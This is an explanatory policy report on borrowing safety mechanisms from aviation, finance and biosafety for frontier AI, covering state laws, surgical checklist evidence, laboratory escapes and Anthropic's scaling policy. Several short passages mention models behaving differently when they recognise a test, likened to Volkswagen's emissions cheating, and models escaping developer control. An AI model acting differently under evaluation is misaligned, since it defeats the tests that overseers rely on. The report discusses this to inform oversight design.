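# Lessons for AI Governance from Aviation Checklists, Financial Disclosure and Biosafety Protocols

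## The three industries and the present rules for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A handful of companies develop them, and governments have only recently begun to write safety rules for those companies. Many of the proposals now before legislators copy aircraft certification, company audits or sealed laboratories from older industries. Those mechanisms took decades and many disasters to reach their present form, and each addresses a particular kind of failure.

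### The failures behind the older rules

In October 1935, Boeing's prototype for a new Army bomber, the Model 299, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two men. The crew, which included one of the Army's most experienced test pilots, had forgotten to release a lock that holds the control surfaces still on the ground. Investigators found nothing wrong with the design. Even skilled people forget steps, especially routine ones they have performed correctly hundreds of times. After the crash, Army pilots wrote a short list of steps to follow, and checklists have been part of flying ever since.

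Financial regulation had to deal with concealment, because a company that sells shares knows far more about its business than buyers do and has good reason to hide bad news. After the crash of 1929, Congress required companies that sell securities to the public to publish the facts an investor would need, along with independently audited accounts. Officials do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. Regulators supervise banks more closely, because a failing bank harms depositors and other banks that had no part in its decisions. Government examiners read a bank's internal records and can order it to change its practices.

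Biotechnology's safety rules aim to keep pathogens from escaping the laboratory. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox after catching a strain that a laboratory on the floor below her was studying. The world's last natural case had occurred the year before. Nobody has established how the virus reached her. One mistake can spread a pathogen to people with no connection to the laboratory, and the pathogen can't be recalled, so the rules apply early. Laboratories match their barriers to the danger of the organism, and committees review certain experiments before they begin.

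These are the main American bodies that run the mechanisms:

| Body | Field | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Aviation | Writes safety rules, certifies aircraft designs, airlines and pilots, and can ground them |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Aviation and other transport | Investigates accidents and recommends changes |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Finance | Enforces the disclosure laws on companies that sell securities to the public |
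| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Finance | Writes and enforces rules for brokers, with the industry's money and under SEC oversight |
| Bank supervisors (chiefly the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) | Banking | Examine banks' risks and controls, with staff who work continuously on the largest banks |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Biotechnology | Funds research and sets safety conditions for genetic engineering at institutions that take its money |
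| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Biotechnology | Publishes the national biosafety manual with the NIH and oversees laboratories that hold dangerous human pathogens |

The agencies have different powers. The FAA can ground an aircraft, while the NTSB can only make recommendations. The NIH's power over laboratories comes largely from their desire for grants, which would have little influence on an AI developer with investors and paying customers.

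### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which start out random. A large model may have hundreds of billions of them or more. In training, computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this across trillions of words. Engineers do not program the model's abilities directly, and they cannot yet reliably identify them by examining the weights. Unlike an aircraft designer, who knows what each part is for, an AI developer learns much of what a model can do by trying it.

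Laws usually pick out frontier models by the amount of calculation that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. California, New York and Illinois all draw the line at more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds to get there, a little over 3,000 years, while 20,000 such chips running together at full speed would need about 58 days. (FLOP is a total. FLOPS, with the extra letter, usually means operations per second, and writers on policy sometimes mix the two up.)

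Computing power is a convenient measure for legislators because a company knows how much it plans to use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has begun a training run that it intends to carry past the computing threshold. New York and Illinois also count the computing power used after the first long phase, pretraining, when developers improve the model with example answers (fine-tuning) and by rewarding successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning). A developer can therefore cross the threshold by continuing to work on a model that began below it. Computing power is still a proxy, because better methods can produce a more dangerous model from less computation while the threshold stays the same.

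Developers test a model during and after training. Their staff, sometimes with an independent evaluator, check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. They also attack the model's safeguards to see how easily they fail.

A developer's staff often use a model before the public can, to write software and to do research, including work on the next model. This is called internal deployment, and some models are never released more widely. It matters when drafting rules because the usual legal definition of "deploy" excludes it. The New York law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company could use a model throughout its own offices for a year without deploying it.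 Both legislatures covered internal use in separate provisions.

Developers usually release a model by giving users access over the internet. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw the model. Some developers instead publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Developers also often revise the models they offer over the internet. New York and Illinois require a new report for a "substantially modified version", but they leave each large developer to explain how it decides when a change is substantial.

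### The documents that carry developers' safety claims

Three kinds of document recur throughout the debate. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. The state laws call it a "frontier AI framework", and some policy writers call it a safety and security protocol. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, abilities and known faults. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the combined danger from all of a developer's models, after safeguards. It can cover the models a company keeps for itself, which outsiders may know little about even if the company publishes a candid system card for every model it sells.

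Developers published such documents voluntarily before any state required them. New York's legislature acknowledged this in its findings and said it was making disclosure compulsory because the information was inconsistent and insufficient. The state laws build on these documents. A developer may include the required transparency report in its system card, and a large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, though it still chooses most of the commitments in that framework.

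### The rules that bind developers in December 2026

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier models, but only California's is in force so far. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill that would have placed duties on providers of computing power and auditors as well as developers, and would have required a means of shutting a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared the state bills and found that the most demanding proposals failed while those closer to industry practice became law.

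New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced most of it and brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

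| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Key dates | Main authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, not yet in force | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
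| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| US federal law | No binding regime for frontier models | None | None; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement |

The three state laws have the same basic structure. They impose basic duties on anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and fuller duties on a "large frontier developer", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All three require developers to publish information about risk and to report serious incidents to the state. They focus on catastrophe, defined narrowly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by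 giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

Illinois went further than the others by requiring an annual independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Act's 2028 start date applies to the framework and the audit. On a plain reading, the provisions on transparency reports and incident reports take effect with the rest of the Act in January 2027. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois before operating there. This filing is more like a registration than a licence, since it covers names, owners and contact details, and no official examines the model. None of the three states requires developers to obtain approval before releasing a model.

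The fines are small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind California's approach. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may arrive after the harm. The state therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Both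 judgments concern the design of the laws. There is no evidence yet that these laws prevent accidents, because one state has applied its law for less than a year and the other two have not yet applied theirs.

CSIS found that the European Union's AI Act covers more models than any of the American state laws and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and mitigate risks, secure their models and report incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Companies may follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

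Congress has passed nothing comparable. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation, and in December 2025 it ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its position shifted somewhat in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered a government review before release, but its June order set up only a voluntary scheme. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government still had other powers, and on 12 June it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

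Federal legislation could displace the state laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also want to override them, but in exchange for a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. November's midterm elections produced a Congress with more appetite for regulation. Londono (2026), arguing for a light federal law in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must still survive a presidential veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to outlast the election and considers a federal standard possible.

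### The analogies now in play

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, by the summer of 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all publicly supported outside testing before release, and each had picked an existing institution to copy. OpenAI's Sam Altman looked to nuclear energy and the International Atomic Energy Agency, while the other two looked to aviation and finance. Biotechnology provides an older analogy. Critics noted that the three companies already have the lawyers and security staff that certification requires, while smaller rivals do not.

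Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes an FAA for AI, a federal regulator that could block a company from releasing a model from the regulator's first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a FINRA for AI, a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become mandatory. Biosafety levels for AI would grade models by danger and set the containment required for each grade, as Anthropic began doing for its own models in 2023.

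## Judging whether a safety mechanism will work in another industry

Creating an FAA or a FINRA for AI would mean taking a mechanism that works in one industry and trying to get the same effect in another. Such transfers have a mixed record. The best-documented case is the checklist, which hospitals borrowed from aviation. In eight pilot hospitals, deaths after surgery fell by almost half after teams began using a checklist. When hospitals across a Canadian province adopted checklists soon afterwards, deaths barely changed.

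### Support factors and the five questions

*Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, argues that a good study can show that a policy worked in one place, but that this is not enough to predict that it will work in another. A planner also needs to know how the policy produced its effect and what other conditions it needed, which the book calls support factors. A match, for example, lights a fire only where there is oxygen and something dry to burn, but someone who has only struck matches in dry rooms might not realise that dryness matters.

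One of the book's cases is about class size. An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s showed that young pupils learned more in smaller classes. The schools in the experiment had enough qualified teachers and classrooms. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996 and saw much less benefit. Its schools suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms, so they hired many people without full qualifications and took over rooms meant for other activities.

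We can write a safety mechanism's contribution to the outcome as *b* × *x*, where *x* is the amount of the mechanism and *b* is the strength of its support factors. When *b* is close to zero, increasing *x* achieves almost nothing. A study's average result depends on the value of *b* in the places studied, but readers can't work out that value from the result alone.

Anyone who wants to transfer a safety mechanism to frontier AI can therefore ask five questions:

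1. What failure does the mechanism prevent? The answer should name an event, such as a crew taking off with the controls locked, and not just an aim such as "safety".
2. By what causal steps does it prevent that failure? Somebody has to act differently because of the mechanism, and that change has to lead to less harm.
3. Which support factors does it rely on? They may include skills, equipment, incentives, information and legal powers.
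4. Are those support factors present in frontier AI? If one is missing, a rule might be able to supply it.
5. What would show that the mechanism is failing? A useful sign appears before a disaster and does not depend only on the word of the people under the rule.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

Surgical teams usually know the right precautions but sometimes omit them. For example, someone may give an antibiotic too late to prevent an infection, or nobody may warn the anaesthetist to expect heavy bleeding. Researchers working with the World Health Organization (WHO) designed a 19-item checklist to prevent such lapses. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, just before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items remind people of a step. Others require them to talk to each other, such as when everyone gives their name and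 role and the surgeon describes what might go wrong. The checklist could therefore save lives both by reducing forgotten steps and by improving teamwork.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before their hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The eight hospitals ranged from Seattle and London to rural Tanzania. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The reduction in deaths was clearest in the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. In the four richer ones it fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a difference that chance could explain.

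Results from individual hospitals give some idea of how the list worked. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. That is consistent with teams forgetting fewer steps. At one of the richer hospitals, teams already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94 per cent of patients, and that figure didn't change. Complications there still fell from 11.6 to 7 per cent. Fewer forgotten steps can't easily explain that improvement, but better teamwork or something unrelated to the list might.

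Each pilot hospital also had a local researcher in charge, support from its management and a full-time data collector. The local leaders identified their hospital's weaknesses before they introduced the checklist, adapted it to local practice and taught staff to use it. Each hospital started with one to four operating theatres. All of them already had the two expensive items on the list, antibiotics and blood oxygen monitors, although staff had used them inconsistently.

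### Why Ontario's results were different

Toronto General, one of the pilot hospitals, is in Ontario, where the health ministry required all hospitals from July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing a three-month period before each hospital adopted the checklist with the fourth to sixth months afterwards. Deaths within 30 days or during the hospital stay fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant. Complications went from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

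Surgeons disagreed about what these numbers could prove. Atul Gawande, whose research team had helped design the checklist, argued in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study was too small to detect the benefit, partly because a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which is rarely fatal. Urbach and colleagues maintained that they had more than enough operations to find an effect as large as the pilot's. Both points are right. The study's best estimate was a 9 per cent fall in the odds of death, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. That nearly rules out a halving of deaths but is consistent with a modest benefit. A study would need about 290,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as Ontario had, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent.

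Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the pilot hospitals' rate with it, though about 60 per cent of Ontario's patients had day surgery.

Another explanation is that many teams didn't use the list properly. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but these were their own figures, and the province had not required formal team training. British hospitals also reported almost universal use, but according to Gawande, observers there saw staff follow the critical elements in only 9 per cent of cases. The problem persists. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian team's recordings of 212 blood-vessel procedures, which showed that what staff reported differed from what they did. More experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the list.

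The pilot study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so any other improvement in care during that year would have made the checklist seem more effective. Staff also knew that researchers were measuring their results, and people often work more carefully when someone is watching. Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the operating theatre didn't change the conclusion, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

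Later research has not settled the matter. *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) presents both sides of the dispute. Urbach and Dimick, the sceptics, noted that the one published randomised trial covered only two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths, and critics had faulted its methods. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) assessed three analyses that pooled the results of earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths, but most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño rated confidence in the pooled results as critically low.

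The training and local support that accompany a surgical checklist may matter more than the checklist itself. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a programme of coaching, team training and checklist use had 22 per cent fewer deaths after inpatient surgery, while the state's other hospitals saw no such change. Urbach and Dimick object that hospitals that finish such a programme differ from those that don't, and might have improved anyway. Scotland spent several years introducing the checklist with local support, and surgical deaths fell by 39 per cent. Patients who did not have surgery saw no comparable improvement, which makes a general rise in the quality of care a less likely explanation. Haynes and Gawande accept that the checklist's effect may be inseparable from that of the training that comes with it, but reply that even motivated teams need a tool.

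A checklist combined with training and local leadership probably reduces complications, but an order to use one can produce reports of near-perfect compliance with little visible benefit. Researchers often cannot tell the two situations apart. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, a systematic review of 300 studies, found that only 38 per cent of them described how teams completed the list. The ministry couldn't have detected a problem from Ontario's compliance figure, because a hospital whose staff merely ticked the boxes could report the same number as one whose staff used the list well.

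Pilots share the danger created by their own errors, which is another support factor that hospitals lack. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a surgeon and patient safety pioneer, observed that a pilot goes down with the plane, whereas the patient bears almost all the consequences of a medical error. AI developers are more like surgeons than pilots, since most of the people a dangerous model could harm don't work for the developer.

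### Infections in intensive care

The other well-known medical checklist came from Michigan. Intensive-care staff often insert a catheter into a large vein, which can let in bacteria that cause a deadly bloodstream infection. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) tested precautions that included hand washing and sterile barriers. A US government summary, *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, reports that the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The raw means imply a reduction of 82 per cent, while the usually quoted figure of 66 per cent is the estimate from the study's statistical model.

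To take part, each Michigan hospital needed a signed letter from its chief executive promising to supervise the work and meet the team regularly. Each team included a doctor, a nurse and a hospital leader, and the hospitals agreed to submit data for analysis. According to Leape, they spent five months on training, joint calls and data collection before the intervention began.

English hospitals repeated the programme from 2009 to 2011 as Matching Michigan. In *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, published in 2013, Julian Bion and colleagues reported that infection rates in adult units fell by 60 per cent, although units differed considerably in how they detected and reported infections. The programme may not have caused much of the fall. Researchers who visited units for *Explaining Matching Michigan* found staff widely using the recommended precautions, even in two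 units that had not joined. In 11 of the 17 participating units they studied, a new system for collecting data was the main or only response to the programme. A checklist can prevent little where staff have already stopped making the mistake, which is why the first question is about a specific failure.

### How frontier AI differs from the three industries

Frontier AI differs from aviation, finance and biotechnology in seven ways that bear on support factors:

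| Feature | Older industries | Frontier AI | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | An aircraft design can stay in service for decades | Developers replace their best models within months | Learning from experience before the product changes |
| Measure of danger | Accidents per flight, a bank's capital, a pathogen's lethality | No agreed measure | Setting a threshold that means the same to everyone |
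| Number of firms | Hundreds of airlines, thousands of listed companies and laboratories | A handful of developers | Comparing firms and finding experts with no ties to them |
| Purpose | An aircraft has specified uses and limits | One model can write software, give medical advice and help with chemistry | Testing every important use |
| Copying | Each new aircraft takes months and a factory to build | Anyone who has the weights can copy them cheaply | Recalling a dangerous product |
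| Accident data | Investigators have studied thousands of air accidents | Very few examples of the worst harms | Knowing whether a rule works |
| Response to testing | A wing cannot tell that it is in a test | A model may recognise a test and behave differently | Trusting test results |

Some of these contrasts are matters of degree. Pathogens copy themselves too, and two companies build most of the world's large airliners. Having only a few developers to oversee can make a regulator's job easier, because its staff can get to know each company well.

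Without an agreed measure of danger, developers and regulators rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that benchmarks become less accurate once developers start optimising for them. One possible remedy is to keep the test questions private. In the paper's computer simulation of the AI market, private benchmarks brought scores closer to users' satisfaction in most cases but widened the gap in a few. A simulation can only suggest what might happen in the real market, but this one gives a reason to doubt that secrecy alone would fix the problem. The paper also notes that aviation and clinical trials use compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports to keep their measurements reliable.

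The lack of accident data limits what evaluators can learn from counting disasters. Haynes and colleagues could detect a fall in deaths among about 7,700 surgical patients because more than one in a hundred died before the checklist was introduced. The catastrophes that the state AI laws are meant to prevent should be far rarer, so even if a law halved their frequency, the count might not show it for decades. Evaluators will have to check intermediate steps instead, such as whether outside testers find serious faults and whether the developer then fixes or delays the model.

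Products in the older industries rarely behave differently when tested, but Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI model, however, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. An AI test is informative only if the model cannot tell it from real use or evaluators also have evidence from real use.

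### The dispute over analogies

Some critics think differences like these make the older industries a poor guide to AI. Scholars have argued this most fully about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and collects the objections to doing so. A nuclear weapon is a narrow kind of device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can find nuclear material more easily than they can monitor software. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning, whereas private companies lead in AI. The bombing of Hiroshima convinced the world that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but there is no such agreement about AI. There has also been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check how events would have gone under different rules.

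An analogy can also lead people to accept a conclusion without examining the argument for it. Someone who starts from the FAA will tend to picture an agency that can take a product out of service, while someone who starts from FINRA will tend to picture a body funded by the industry. AI companies have a strong interest in which analogy legislators use.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies are very different. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and deterrence. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. And it provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for such control, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the United States' lead. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for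 AI is also a lesson. But Hatz accepts that copying a policy directly requires close similarity, so this defence is more useful to someone looking for ideas or warnings than to someone drafting a rule.

A drafter can learn more by comparing specific mechanisms than by comparing whole technologies. Sastry and colleagues (2024), reviewed by Hatz, compare controls on uranium with possible controls on advanced AI chips. Like uranium, chips are physical objects that come from a concentrated supply chain, but they are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. And a thief who takes a trained model's weights doesn't have to repeat the training, a problem with no direct nuclear equivalent. So chip controls might limit who can train a frontier model, but they would do much less to stop a finished model from spreading.

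The hospital studies support this way of reasoning, because they show that general resemblance is a poor guide to whether a checklist will help. An operating theatre has little in common with a cockpit, yet a checklist can help in both. Complications fell at Toronto General during the pilot, as they did at all eight sites, but barely changed across Ontario, even though the province's other hospitals had a great deal in common with Toronto General.

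Nobody can be sure of having found every support factor. Ontario introduced its checklists in line with the WHO's recommendations. Leape admitted that even specialists in patient safety had not expected a single change of practice to need so much support. In frontier AI, much of the relevant evidence about incentives and working habits is inside a few companies. The lack of an essential support factor is a strong reason to expect a mechanism to fail, but having all the known ones is a weaker reason to expect success, because others may have gone unnoticed.

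## Setting hazard levels and matching containment

Before training a new model, a developer has to decide how closely to guard it. Microbiologists make a similar decision whenever they begin work on a virus, and since the 1970s they have used a graded scale to make it. The scale covers the ways an organism can escape, whether inside an infected worker or through air, waste or equipment, and it lets harmless work go ahead without expensive barriers.

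### From Asilomar to the four biosafety levels

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into the cells of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. One planned experiment would have put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether the result would be harmful. Scientists agreed to pause the most worrying experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

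The conference statement, by Paul Berg and four colleagues, sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and recommended containment to match. The containment was partly physical, such as cabinets and air filters, and partly biological, using host organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. A team under Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients the gut doesn't supply and would be killed by bile salts.

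The NIH turned this scheme into rules for the institutions it funded. Its 1976 Guidelines set out four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4, and three grades of host, EK1 to EK3, and let scientists offset a lower grade of one with a higher grade of the other. Certain experiments with primate DNA could be done in a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host, or in a P3 laboratory with the more thoroughly disabled EK3 host. The first rules were strict because there was little evidence about the danger. The NIH began relaxing them in 1978, as experiments accumulated without signs of harm.

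In 1984 the NIH and the CDC published the first edition of the national biosafety manual, which set four biosafety levels for work with all kinds of pathogens. A biosafety level describes a laboratory and its working practices, while organisms are rated separately by risk group. Organisms in risk group 1 don't make healthy adults ill, and those in group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Organisms in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or fatal disease, which may be treatable for group 3 but usually isn't for group 4.

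Each biosafety level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more:

| Biosafety level | What it adds | Typical organism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand washing, no food or drink, work on an open bench | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
| 2 | Limits on who may enter, training with pathogens, a ventilated cabinet for steps that could spray droplets | *Salmonella* |
| 3 | A cabinet for all open work with the organism, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward and does not recirculate | The tuberculosis bacterium |
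| 4 | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out, filtered exhaust air and sterilised liquid waste | Ebola virus |

The biosafety level often has the same number as the organism's risk group, but it doesn't have to. Staff choose the level by considering first the organism, then how much of it they will handle, how concentrated it will be, and whether any step involves needles or could throw fine droplets into the air. They also consider their own experience and the state of their equipment. A biosafety specialist or committee then reviews the choice.

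The virus that causes COVID-19 stays in the same risk group whatever a laboratory does with it, but the containment it requires depends on the procedure. The CDC's guidance allowed laboratories to run routine diagnostic tests on patients' swabs at level 2, but called for level 3 when scientists grew the virus in cell cultures. A swab holds a limited amount of virus, and in the usual test a technician soon destroys the virus with chemicals, because the test needs only its genetic material. Growing the virus produces large amounts of it, live and concentrated, so a single splash could infect someone who breathes in the droplets.

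In 2020 the WHO moved away from the four numbered levels in its laboratory manual, partly because users had assumed that a group 3 organism always needs a level 3 laboratory. The new edition starts with core requirements and adds measures according to a local risk assessment.

### The record of infections and escapes

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2023) draws on journals and news reports. It counts 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. Anthrax bacteria, poliovirus and the original SARS virus each escaped three times.

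Half of the infected people, 154, caught *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which laboratories normally handle at level 2. The CDC has traced outbreaks of it to American teaching and clinical laboratories, where students and technicians work with live cultures. One of the people who died was a Russian scientist who caught Ebola in 2004 after pricking herself with a contaminated needle in a laboratory built to the highest standard of containment.

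These figures cannot show that level 4 laboratories are safer than level 2 laboratories, because there are far more level 2 laboratories. To compare them, researchers would need to divide the number of infections by the hours worked at each level, and nobody collects those hours worldwide. Nobody has run a trial of the levels either. The case for the levels is that filters capture particles, sealed suits keep them out, and there have been few known escapes in two decades.

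The real number of accidents is certainly higher. In 1951 S. Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike reported that a survey of about 5,000 American laboratories had found 1,342 infections, only about a third of which had been published. If the same share were published today, the 309 infections in the review would represent roughly 930. Today's share is unknown and probably varies widely between countries. Under-reporting also distorts comparisons, since a laboratory that investigates every fever will appear more dangerous than one that investigates none. Similarly, a country's safety record may seem to worsen when its reporting improves.

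One of the best-documented escapes came to light in August 2007, when cattle on a farm in Surrey, England, fell ill with foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very easily among livestock but hardly ever infects people. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in nature, but the government-funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial were both using it at nearby Pirbright. The site held a licence for the highest category of animal pathogens. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive concluded that waste water containing live virus had probably leaked from old drains on its way to the final treatment plant. Heavy rain then brought it to the surface, and lorries from a building project carried contaminated mud past the farm. The outbreak infected animals on eight farms and cost the government and the livestock industry well over £100 million.

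Officials had assigned the right level, but a pipe between two organisations was faulty. Both had known for years that the drains needed work and had not agreed who should pay for it. A hazard scale only helps if somebody keeps checking the barriers, including routine ones outside the laboratory, such as drains.

### The scales that AI developers wrote for themselves

In September 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic said it had modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a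 low level of ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

In that first version, an ASL described both the model and the protection it required. Anthropic separated the two in an October 2024 revision. Capability thresholds now described what a model could do, such as significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and ASLs described the safeguards. Biosafety distinguishes risk groups from biosafety levels in the same way.

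Anthropic began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stricter level as a precaution. Eight days before the release, the company had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The change may have been justified, but Anthropic was revising a standard that it had to meet itself.

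A much larger revision, version 3, followed in February 2026. It dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause training or hold back a model if the company couldn't provide the safeguards required at the model's level. It also separated the steps Anthropic would take on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry, and put most of the stricter requirements for future models in the second group. The new version introduced regular risk reports as well. Anthropic argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a pause by one careful company would let less careful ones set the pace of AI development.

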